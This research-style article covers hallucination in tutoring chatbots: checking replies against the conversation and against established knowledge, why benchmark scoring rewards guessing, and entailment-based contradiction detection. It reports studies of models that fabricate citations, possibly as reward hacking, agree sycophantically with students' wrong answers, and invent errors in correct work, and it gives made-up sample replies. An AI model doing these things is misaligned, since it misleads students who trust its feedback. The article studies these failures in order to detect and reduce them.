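# Hallucination in educational chatbots: checking tutoring responses against the conversation and against established knowledge

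## Two ways a tutoring chatbot's answer can be wrong

A tutoring chatbot is a program that teaches by conversation, replying to the questions and attempted solutions a student types. Such programs have existed for decades. In older ones, such as AutoTutor, people wrote the dialogue in advance, and rules often chose which reply the student saw. *MathDial* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) points out that extending such a system takes a great deal of writing by hand and that the rules soon become complicated. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023) credits these older tutors with learning gains comparable, in specific domains, to those from human tutors.

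A generative tutor composes its replies instead. It rests on a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* sets the task out formally. Let H = (u₁, …, uₙ) be the conversation history, where each u is one turn by the student or the tutor. Some tutors also receive supplied material K, such as a textbook chapter or a list of grammar rules, and researchers call tying a reply to such material grounding. The response y is the next turn. If its tokens are y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the model gives it the probability

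p(y | H, K) = p(y₁ | H, K) × p(y₂ | y₁, H, K) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, H, K) × …

Where nobody supplies material, K simply drops out. (The full version also conditions on a teaching move, such as giving a hint.)

A chatbot that chooses among prepared replies mainly risks picking one that does not suit the moment, because an author can check the replies before any student sees them. A chatbot that composes its own replies can also get the facts wrong. In the same 2023 paper, four annotators graded replies to learners of Italian, some written by generative models and some picked by a retrieval model from existing tutor replies. Every system scored about as well as the human-written replies for factual correctness, but the retrieval model alone did badly on whether its replies followed from the conversation. Although the models were tiny by current standards and the lessons very simple, the results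 show that a reply can be correct and still not fit what came before.

### Hallucination and the two checks

Researchers call these failures hallucinations. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to psychology, where it means an unreal perception that feels real. Hallucinated text is similar in that it reads fluently and appears to have a basis. The survey defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. This definition suits summarising and translating, which always have a source, but a tutoring chatbot often has no source beyond the conversation. Tutoring therefore needs a wider definition, in which a hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false, or that conflicts with or lacks support in the material it should be based on. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault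 and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination in conversation similarly, as statements that the available evidence or the conversational context contradicts or fails to support.

A local contradiction check tests whether the tutor's response conflicts with the conversation history, which includes the problem statement and everything the student and tutor have said so far. Global factuality verification tests whether the response agrees with established knowledge outside the conversation.

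A school algebra problem shows how far apart the answers can be. A gasoline tank is 7/8 full, and after a driver uses 12 gallons, it is half full. If x is the tank's capacity, then 7/8x − 12 = 1/2x, so 3/8x = 12 and x = 32. A student writes the right equation but makes a mistake in solving it. Adding 12 to both sides and multiplying by 8 should give 7x = 4x + 96, but the student writes 7x − 96 = 4x + 96, which in effect counts the 96 twice, and gets 64. The problem and the student's mistake come from *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026). The replies below that endorse 64 and state 32 closely resemble replies in that paper, and the two that mention 48 are made up.

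| Tutor's reply | Against the conversation | Against established knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| "64 is correct" | Fits what the student said | False |
| "You answered 48" | Misreports the student | Nothing outside the conversation bears on it |
| "The tank holds 32" | Contradicts the student | True |
| "You answered 48, and 48 is correct" | Misreports the student | False |

The reply "64 is correct" agrees with the student, so a checker that only compares it with the student's answer will accept it. The reply is false because a 64-gallon tank would contain 56 gallons at the start and 44 after the drive, whereas half a tank would be 32.

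Only the transcript can show that the chatbot's statement "You answered 48" is false, because no fact about tanks or algebra establishes what the student typed. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists errors about the dialogue history as a separate type. In these errors, the model mixes up names or relations from earlier turns, or draws new wrong inferences from earlier mistakes, and the distortions accumulate.

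So passing one check is no evidence of passing the other, and a system that runs only one will miss the errors the other is meant to catch.

### When the tutor should contradict the student

"The tank holds 32" is correct, but a naive check against the conversation would flag it because the student has just said 64. Contradicting students is a large part of a tutor's job. A tutor tuned never to conflict with anything in the conversation would endorse every wrong answer it received.

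To avoid treating a student's answer as fact, a checker should keep track of who said what. From the student's turn, it should take the premise "the student answered 64", not "the tank holds 64 gallons". The tutoring response "You answered 48" would then conflict with the premise, but "The tank holds 32" would not.

The parts of a conversation also differ in authority. The problem statement sets the facts, so a tutor that disputes that the tank is 7/8 full has misunderstood the exercise. The student's answer is excellent evidence of what the student thinks, but it is not evidence about the tank. The authority of the tutor's own earlier turns is less clear. If the tutor has already praised the wrong answer, 64, it should contradict itself, preferably while admitting the mistake.

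*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that any definition of hallucination must specify a reference world that determines what is true, a view function that determines which parts of that world the model can see, and a conflict policy for when sources disagree. For a system that answers from retrieved documents, one policy is that the documents override what the model learned in training. A sensible policy for a tutor would use the transcript to determine what people said and what the problem stipulates, and mathematics to determine the answer.

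Instructions to tutors and graders do not always state such a policy. The guideline that Petukhova and colleagues used to generate tutor replies requires a response to be factually correct and, under the same heading, not to contradict what the student has said. Read literally, this rules out any reply that states 32. Presumably the second requirement means that the tutor should not misreport the student. The separate grading instructions do distinguish the two errors, with one category for inventing things in the student's solution and another for incorrect feedback.

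Local and global checks are harder to separate in mathematics. The answer 32 follows from the problem statement, which is part of the conversation, so a local checker good enough at algebra could discover without outside help that "64 is correct" conflicts with the history. The two checks are clearly distinct for facts that somebody has to look up, like the date of a treaty, but they overlap for anything a reader could derive from the question. The practical convention is to treat comparing a response with what people have said as local, and working out the right answer as global.

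A reply can pass both checks and still be poor teaching. Petukhova and colleagues count a reply like "The tank holds 32" as poor because it gives the answer away. Their preferred reply asks the student what equation results from adding 12 to both sides. A question like that asserts almost nothing, so there is very little for either check to test.

### What the checks work with

Both checks usually begin by splitting the reply into claims, which are single checkable statements. "You answered 48, and 48 is correct" contains two claims, the first to be checked against the transcript and the second against mathematics. A checker that gives the whole sentence a single verdict cannot show the student which claim is wrong. Lewis and colleagues' system splits each turn into claims and compares them with both trusted sources and the dialogue history.

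The comparison is often a matter of textual entailment, also called natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text (the premise) implies, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Given the premise "the student answered 64", the hypothesis "the student answered 48" is a contradiction, while "the student is in ninth grade" is left open. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that contradictions of a source are often easier to detect because the checker needs only the two texts. If the source is an article on Paris that never mentions forests, the checker needs another source to test the claim that Paris has Europe's largest rainforest.

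For a problem with a definite answer, the established knowledge can be a reference solution, a worked solution known to be correct that the designers give to a tutor or a checker. The human teachers who wrote the tutor's side of the conversations for Macina and colleagues had one to refer to. A judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's responses, can check a response against either the conversation or established knowledge, but it can also hallucinate because it is a language model.

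### How the survey terms fit, and where they do not

Surveys of hallucination classify errors with two other pairs of terms. Ji and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source. If an article says that the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, contains an extrinsic one. Ji and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness (consistency with the source) from factuality (agreement with knowledge of the world). *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) later made this second pair the main division for large language models. These models mostly answer open questions, and their errors are mostly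 factual.

The terms "local", "intrinsic" and "faithfulness" roughly correspond, at least when the source is the conversation, but "global", "extrinsic" and "factuality" do not, because an extrinsic statement can be true. If the tutor mentions that a US gallon is about 3.8 litres, nothing in the tank conversation supports the remark, but it is true and possibly useful.

Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic also depends on what the designers gave the model. Ji and colleagues say that in dialogue, the source can be the conversation history, supplied knowledge, or both. If the tutor has a reference solution, "64 is correct" contradicts its source, so the error is clearly intrinsic. Without that solution, the same reply is extrinsic unless the grader does the algebra. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) states that a factuality hallucination may be intrinsic or extrinsic.

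The faithfulness category also causes problems, because Huang and colleagues include more in it than contradictions of the context. One subtype is logical inconsistency. In their example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly reaches 2x = 8 but then concludes that x = 3. They classify this as a failure of faithfulness because the steps are inconsistent, but in tutoring it is first of all a mathematical error, which global verification should catch. Another subtype is ignoring an instruction. A model asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish answers instead that the capital is Paris. The answer is true and doesn't contradict anything the user said, but it is no use to them.

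*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefines extrinsic hallucination again, as inconsistency with the model's training data, and excludes plain factual error from hallucination altogether. Suppose a user in late 2024 asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held, and a model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers "Tokyo". The answer is out of date, because Paris has hosted since, but it matches the training data and so is not a hallucination under this definition. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where the document puts them, "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document. This distinction is reasonable for developers who want to know what to fix. The wider definition, which includes factual error, suits tutoring better, because a student who writes "Tokyo" in an exam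 loses the mark whether or not the answer matched the model's training data.

Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, agree with *HalluLens* and give a similar example, in which the context dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model gives the true year, 1998. They object that the split between faithfulness and factuality treats any true output as faithful. This seems unfair to the 2022 survey, which separated the two notions because a source might contradict the facts. Their better objection is that the split conflates the cause of an error with the test the output failed. "Local" and "global" refer only to the test, whatever the cause.

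Researchers have not settled on one scheme. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats hallucination and factuality as separate and uses the *HalluLens* tasks. Cossio warns that such inconsistency makes hallucination rates hard to compare between studies. In education research, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025), a review of 70 empirical studies, uses "intrinsic" for errors that stem from limits in the model's internal knowledge and "extrinsic" for errors that stem from misreading the prompt. This is nearly the reverse of the 2022 usage. Under these definitions, "you answered 48" would probably count as extrinsic.

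## Why generative tutors produce false statements

A language model learns most of what it can do in pretraining, when its developers adjust it to give high probability to the text in a very large collection of writing. It learns nearly perfect spelling and grammar because the same patterns recur in millions of documents. It is less reliable on a birthday that appeared only once, in an obituary, because nothing else in the collection helps to predict the date and hundreds of wrong dates would look just as plausible.

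Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) built a general theory on this difference in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if the date was known. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Their theory explains why pretraining produces such errors and why later training fails to remove them.

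### Why pretraining produces errors

The argument compares generating text with an easier task, sorting existing text into valid statements and errors. Let V be the set of plausible statements that are valid and E the set of plausible statements that are false. In the best case for the model, the training data contain only statements from V. Suppose a test draws half its items from the training distribution and half at random from E. Any language model can be used to classify these items by labeling an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and "error" otherwise.

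Write err_iiv (for "is it valid") for the share of test items the model misclassifies, and err for the share of its own output that is false. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the test. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model misclassifies it as valid, the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The model can also misclassify a valid statement by giving it a probability below the threshold. At most |V| statements are misclassified this way, so together they receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability. If they make up a large share of real text, and the model puts about the right total probability below the threshold, most of that probability must go to false statements. The term δ measures how far the model is from the right total. It is a weak measure of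 calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by rescaling its probabilities.

To illustrate the bound, suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classes every date as an error. It misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. If "I don't know" counts as a second valid answer, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 2/364, or just over 99%, and the true error rate is 364/365.

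For arbitrary facts like these, the theory also gives a bound in terms of the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. It builds on an estimator of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. With N training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

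err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of birthday facts appear once and N is a hundred million, the correction terms take off about two percentage points, so a calibrated pretrained model would be wrong at least 18% of the time.

Country capitals appear often in the training data, so their singleton rate is near zero. The bound therefore doesn't predict errors on them, and models in fact rarely get capitals wrong. Most of a school syllabus is probably more like capitals than like obituaries. The theory therefore suggests that a tutor will be fairly reliable on the core of a subject and much less reliable on a minor historical figure or the rules of one particular course.

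Language models also make errors that the rarity of a fact doesn't explain. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the argument published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that invented references are a notorious problem even though books and articles are usually mentioned many times. They suggest that a neural network simply stores titles less well than a database does. Letter counting is a clearer example of errors caused by a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", probably because it receives the word as the tokens D/EEP/SEE/K and not as letters. Models also repeat errors in their training data and do worse on questions unlike those they trained on.

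### Why later training leaves the guesses in

The bound applies to pretrained models, but students use models that have also gone through post-training. In this stage, developers turn the pretrained model into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Post-training could in principle remove every hallucination. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only from a database and a calculator and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

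Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't happened because developers choose models by their benchmark scores, and most scoring rules reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model is 30% confident in its answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and abstaining has an expected score of 0. Guessing is still the better choice at 1% confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its rubric might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

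The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with confidence c expects

c − (1 − c) × t/(1−t)

from answering. This is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the cost is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.)

| Confidence | Wrong answer costs 0 | Costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
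|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Several exams for people have used such penalties. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so the model can adjust to it, and to do this in the benchmarks developers already compete on.

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They added a safeguard: the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. For GPT-5, wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% and right answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy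 would reject the safeguard in both cases. When the scoring rule was included in the questions, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without it, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so they did worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

This shows that accuracy scores discourage a particular fix. It is weaker evidence that such scores caused the hallucinations, since the experiment did not include training a model under a different rule. The paper also acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A student is not going to type "answer only if you are 75% sure", so whoever builds the tutor would have to choose the threshold.

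### Replies and rival explanations

Some researchers doubt that better incentives could eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that incentives to guess amplify a baseline error rate that imperfect data and theoretical limits would guarantee anyway. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a stronger claim, a 2024 proof by Xu and co-authors that no language model can match a computable "ground truth" function on all inputs. But OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain from answering.

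The disagreement is partly about how to define hallucination. If it means any departure from the right answer, then "I don't know" presumably counts whenever an answer exists, and nobody can avoid hallucinating entirely. If it means a confident falsehood, a tutor can avoid it by abstaining. A tutor's designer should care more about the second meaning, though a tutor that always abstains is useless.

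Another explanation attributes false statements more to human feedback. People tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes, so training on their preferences can reward agreement over accuracy. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies how to get models to abstain, cites evidence that such training can also amplify overconfident wording. This fits the incentive account, since human raters who don't check answers also reward convincing guesses.

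*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) is the most direct test so far. It used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare open models before and after post-training. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three original base models. A control prompt showed that the demand for a longer answer didn't explain all of the increase.

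Pretraining alone is unlikely to explain these figures. But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting data, that the increase would be greatest where models had the most incentive to fabricate, and it was not. The results could also come from training models to follow instructions, because a model trained this way will supply three references when a student asks for three. The study did not vary the reward during training, so it cannot establish the cause. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to leading models.

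### What tutoring adds

A tutor can go wrong in several more ways than a question-answering system, because it has to be right about the student as well as the world, and it usually has to say something useful about an attempt that may contain a mistake. The replies below are invented, and refer to the gasoline tank that holds 32 gallons and the student who answered 64.

| Cause | Example of a false reply | Kind of error |
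|---|---|---|
| Doing every part of the job in one step | "Your starting equation is wrong" | Global; local if the tutor misquotes the student's work |
| Expecting a mistake | "You made a slip", to a student who correctly got 32 | Global |
| Accepting a false premise | "Right, so the driver set out with 56 gallons" | Global |
| Losing track of the conversation | "You said the driver used 16 gallons" | Local |
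| Answering when course material is silent | "Your course wants the answer in litres" | Global if false; otherwise merely unsupported |

**One step.** To reply to the student, a tutor must solve the problem, read the student's working, find the first wrong line and phrase a hint that doesn't give the answer away. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, note that effective human tutors do these things in order, whereas many tutoring models did them all at once. The model's assessment of the solution was never written down, and one frequent result was that it accepted a wrong solution as correct. Their alternative separates the verdict from the reply. If s is the student's solution, ŝ a reference solution and v the verdict, then

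p(y, v | H, K) = p(v | s, ŝ) × p(y | H, K, v)

so the model that writes the reply y already has a verdict to work from. In controlled tests this reduced errors, particularly when the verdict was right. The models were from 2023 and 2024. A current reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, can do much of this separation by itself, but only if it spends some of that work on the student's solution as well as on its own.

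The data used to build many experimental tutors always contain something to correct. The dialogues that Macina and colleagues collected begin from a wrong solution, and when Daheim and colleagues reused the problems, they added correct solutions to keep the collection from being skewed towards errors. A model trained mostly on corrections will assign the highest probability to a correction as the next turn, whatever the student wrote. An instruction to "find the student's mistake" has a similar effect. Petukhova and colleagues therefore told their raters that a strong reply must not invent errors in a correct solution. A false correction is a global error because the student's step was mathematically correct. If the tutor supports it by quoting a line the student never wrote, the reply also contains a local error.

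A generative tutor can make false statements by accepting a student's false premise. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with its user sycophancy. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, attributes sycophancy to the fine-tuning that makes models helpful, and warns that it is especially dangerous when someone wants a critical evaluation of their ideas. Students want this kind of evaluation when they show their work to a tutor. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) argues that tutors need benchmarks for sycophancy, and experiments have since measured how tutors respond when students push back.

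The reply about 56 gallons agrees with the student, as "64 is correct" does, so only someone who solves the problem will notice the error. General models still accept some false premises. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results for its model Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded honestly to 80% of questions built on a false premise, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6 and 57% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

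A tutor can lose track of its work with a student over an hour or a term because it may not have the whole transcript when it replies. *LLM Agents for Education* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that summarise earlier exchanges and retrieve the parts that seem relevant, and says they need careful filtering because the records are noisy. A summary that reduces "the student set up the equation correctly but made a slip in solving it" to "the student got the equation wrong" will cause the tutor to misreport the student's work later. Because such errors concern the conversation itself, a checker can catch them only if it has the full transcript. A checker that relies on the same faulty summary will approve the reply.

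Designers often give a tutor lecture notes or a syllabus, and the tutor may invent an answer when students ask about something these do not cover. The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, a review of publications up to 2024, found reports of models inventing information that was missing from a text. Some made up the number of participants in a trial. When given other kinds of paper, models fine-tuned on reports of randomised trials supplied details that a trial report would normally contain.

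A tutor fine-tuned on syllabuses could presumably invent a late-work penalty in the same way. The singleton argument applies to facts like this, which may appear on one web page or on none. Neither of the two checks would catch the error, because nothing in the conversation contradicts the invented penalty and no encyclopedia lists the real one. Only the course's own documents or staff can confirm what the penalty is.

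In all these cases, tutors can sometimes avoid false statements by saying less. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026) gives a design rule that feedback should not sound authoritative when the system cannot tell whether a solution is correct. Tutors can abstain more easily than most chatbots because they can ask the student a question instead.

### How often current models hallucinate

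In September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for its GPT-6 Astra, against 12.2% for the preceding GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI briefly changed these figures in its announcement to 2% and 9.4%, then restored the originals. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document gave barely any detail about the test, not even the number of questions. A drop of about two thirds between models seems plausible, but people outside the company can't tell what the reported rates are percentages of.

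*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. It defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. The lowest rates in late 2026 were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. A separate net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones.

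These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. The published figures are enough to work out the rest approximately:

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong answers | about 22% | about 5% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score (wrong answers cost 1) | 46 | 54 |
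| Score if wrong answers cost 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also makes more than four times as many false statements. That might be a good trade for a student who will check the answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon looks much safer for one who can't, even though it leaves over a third of the questions without a full answer. Neither model was told about the 3-point penalty for wrong answers, so the last row illustrates the stakes and doesn't predict how the models would behave if they knew about it.

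Models have still improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November of that year, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave about as many wrong answers as right ones. The current version is harder because the firm has removed questions that models found easy. The rise in scores gives some support to the incentive account, since it came after a widely followed ranking began to penalize errors, but the models also improved in many other ways over the same year.

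Newer models do not always abstain more than older ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, when it has no sources to consult, declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It therefore gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. By contrast, *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time on a hard multilingual test and was wrong only 12.1% of the time. Developers can make a model abstain more or less often, so a school that changes to a newer model may get a tutor that abstains less without anyone having decided that it should.

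All of these rates come from short factual questions without a student in the conversation, so they give some evidence of how often global errors occur but almost none of how often a tutor misreports what a student wrote.

### What search and reasoning have changed

Reasoning has helped most with errors that a model can avoid by working carefully. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled DEEPSEEK letter by letter and counted one D. In mathematics, Forlini notes that OpenAI reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. A current model that works through the tank problem will get 32. If it says "64 is correct", it is more likely to have agreed with the student or skipped the algebra than to have done the algebra wrong.

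Reasoning helps less with a fact that was never in the training data, because a model cannot work out something like a person's birthday by reasoning. The four models that scored below zero on SimpleQA under the higher penalties were all reasoning models.

Search fills many of those gaps, and retrieving documents is now a standard way to ground a tutor. But the system may find the wrong document or nothing at all. Naboulsi cites a study published in 2025 that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, even though these tools searched a database of cases before answering. Those products are now old, but Kalai and colleagues give reason to expect some of the problem to remain, because accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing. Searching the web also doesn't help with local errors.

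## Checking a response against the conversation with textual entailment

When a tutor misreports a student's work, its reply contradicts something in the transcript, so a program can look for the error by comparing the reply with earlier turns. The usual method is textual entailment, which was first used in education to grade students. *CALL FOR PARTICIPATION* (Giampiccolo, 2012) invited researchers to build systems that compared a student's short answer with a reference answer and labelled it correct, partially correct, contradictory, irrelevant or outside the subject. A local contradiction check applies the same method to the tutor's reply, comparing it with the earlier conversation.

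### Entailment, contradiction and neutrality

The strict definitions come from logic. Take a premise P and a hypothesis H, and consider every way the world could possibly be.

- P entails H if H is true in every possible world where P is true.
- P contradicts H if there is no possible world where both are true.
- P is neutral towards H if H is true in some of the worlds where P is true and false in others.

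One sentence can entail another without the reverse being true. For example, "The student answered 64" entails "the student gave an answer", but not the other way round. If P contradicts H, however, then H also contradicts P.

These definitions are too strict for ordinary language. *Finding Contradictions in Text* (de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning, 2008) therefore defines two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true together. "Sally sold a boat to John" then contradicts "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. The guidelines that Poliak (2020) collects in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* relax entailment similarly, counting a hypothesis as entailed if a typical reader would conclude that it is most likely true. A tutoring checker needs the looser standard. If a transcript shows only the answer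 64, "the student answered 48" should count as contradicting it, even though the student could have tried twice and given both answers.

The looser standard leads people to disagree about the labels. For *WANLI* (2022), a collection of about 108,000 labelled pairs, two researchers relabelled 80 pairs on which their paid workers had disagreed. The researchers agreed with each other only 49% of the time. In one pair, the premise was that violent crime had dropped by "almost half" and the hypothesis was that it had not dropped by half. One worker chose entailment and the other contradiction. Instructions to annotators also differ. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) reserves the labels entailment and contradiction for hypotheses that are "definitely" true or false. A classifier learns the standard used to label its training data.

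Two sentences can also contradict each other only if they are about the same thing. De Marneffe and colleagues give the example of a text that puts the diameter of Pluto's moon at 25 miles and a hypothesis that puts Titan's at 5,100 kilometres. These don't contradict each other because they describe different moons. In a lesson, "the answer is 32" and "the answer is 15" are compatible if the student has moved on to the next problem.

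### The procedure

A typical check has five steps.

1. Split the reply into claims.
2. Replace pronouns and other references with what they refer to.
3. Choose the earlier statements that will serve as premises.
4. Score each pair of premise and claim for contradiction.
5. Take the highest score, and flag the reply if it is above a threshold.

Lewis and colleagues do the first two steps together by giving a language model instructions and six worked examples. The model processes a whole turn at once, because splitting it into sentences beforehand made the model miss claims that were only implied or that depended on a reference to another sentence. It also extracts claims that a sentence takes for granted. From "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique", it extracts the claim that embroidery is a needlework technique and the claim that the speaker didn't know this.

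References matter more in a dialogue than in an article because "I" and "you" change meaning with the speaker. "I got 64" from the student and "you got 48" from the tutor are about the same person. Under the *WANLI* guidelines, annotators should rewrite such pairs from a single point of view. A tutoring checker can do this by putting everything in the third person, as in "the student got 64" and "the student got 48".

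Suppose the reply y contains claims c₁, …, cₘ and the history supplies premises p₁, …, pₖ. Let s(p, c) be the probability, according to some model, that p contradicts c. Then

score(y) = the maximum of s(pᵢ, cⱼ) over all i and j

and the checker flags y if score(y) is greater than a threshold τ. The maximum is a sensible choice because one real contradiction is enough to make a reply wrong, however many other pairs are compatible. An average would hide it.

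The table shows the procedure applied to two replies from the gasoline tank conversation, "You answered 48" and "The tank holds 32". The scores are made up, but a reasonable model would give similar ones.

| Premise | "The student answered 48" | "The tank holds 32 gallons" |
|---|---|---|
| The tank starts 7/8 full | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| After the driver uses 12 gallons, the tank is half full | 0.01 | 0.03 |
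| The student wrote 7/8x − 12 = 1/2x | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The student answered 64 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Highest score | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Result with τ = 0.5 | Flag | Pass |

Both results are right. If the last premise had been "the tank holds 64 gallons", the second reply would have scored close to 1 and the checker would have flagged a true statement.

### Dialogue NLI and DECODE

The method goes back to attempts to stop chatbots from contradicting themselves in small talk, for example by claiming to be a lawyer and then a doctor. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, reduced the problem to entailment between pairs of sentences. Their chatbot had a persona, a short list of facts about the character it played, and the sentences in that list were the premises. A candidate reply's contradiction score was the classifier's highest confidence that the reply contradicted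 any one of them.

They needed a large number of labelled pairs to train the classifier, and produced most of the labels by rule. Paid workers first reduced each of 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program then attached these triples to lines of dialogue that mentioned the same thing or used very similar words. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment. To get contradictions, the researchers changed one part of a triple:

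- the relation, so that liking to cook conflicts with disliking it
- the entity, so that being short conflicts with being tall
- the number, so that having three sisters conflicts with having four.

This gave 310,110 training pairs. For the most reliable test set, three people labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only the pairs where at least two agreed with the label from the rules. The method needs little human labelling, but it can only produce contradictions that fit the triples, which were nearly all personal facts.

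In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) had people write the contradictions instead. For their dataset, DECODE, workers read part of an existing conversation and continued it with one or two messages so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked the earlier messages involved. To take part, workers had to classify five test conversations correctly, and each could write at most 20 examples. This produced 17,713 contradictory conversations. For development and testing, the researchers used only the 4,121 that three other people had all confirmed, and added an equal number of conversations without contradictions.

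People who contradict themselves on purpose may not do so the way a chatbot does, so Nie and colleagues also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots. Half of these end with the chatbot contradicting itself. Some of the workers were told to goad the chatbot into a contradiction.

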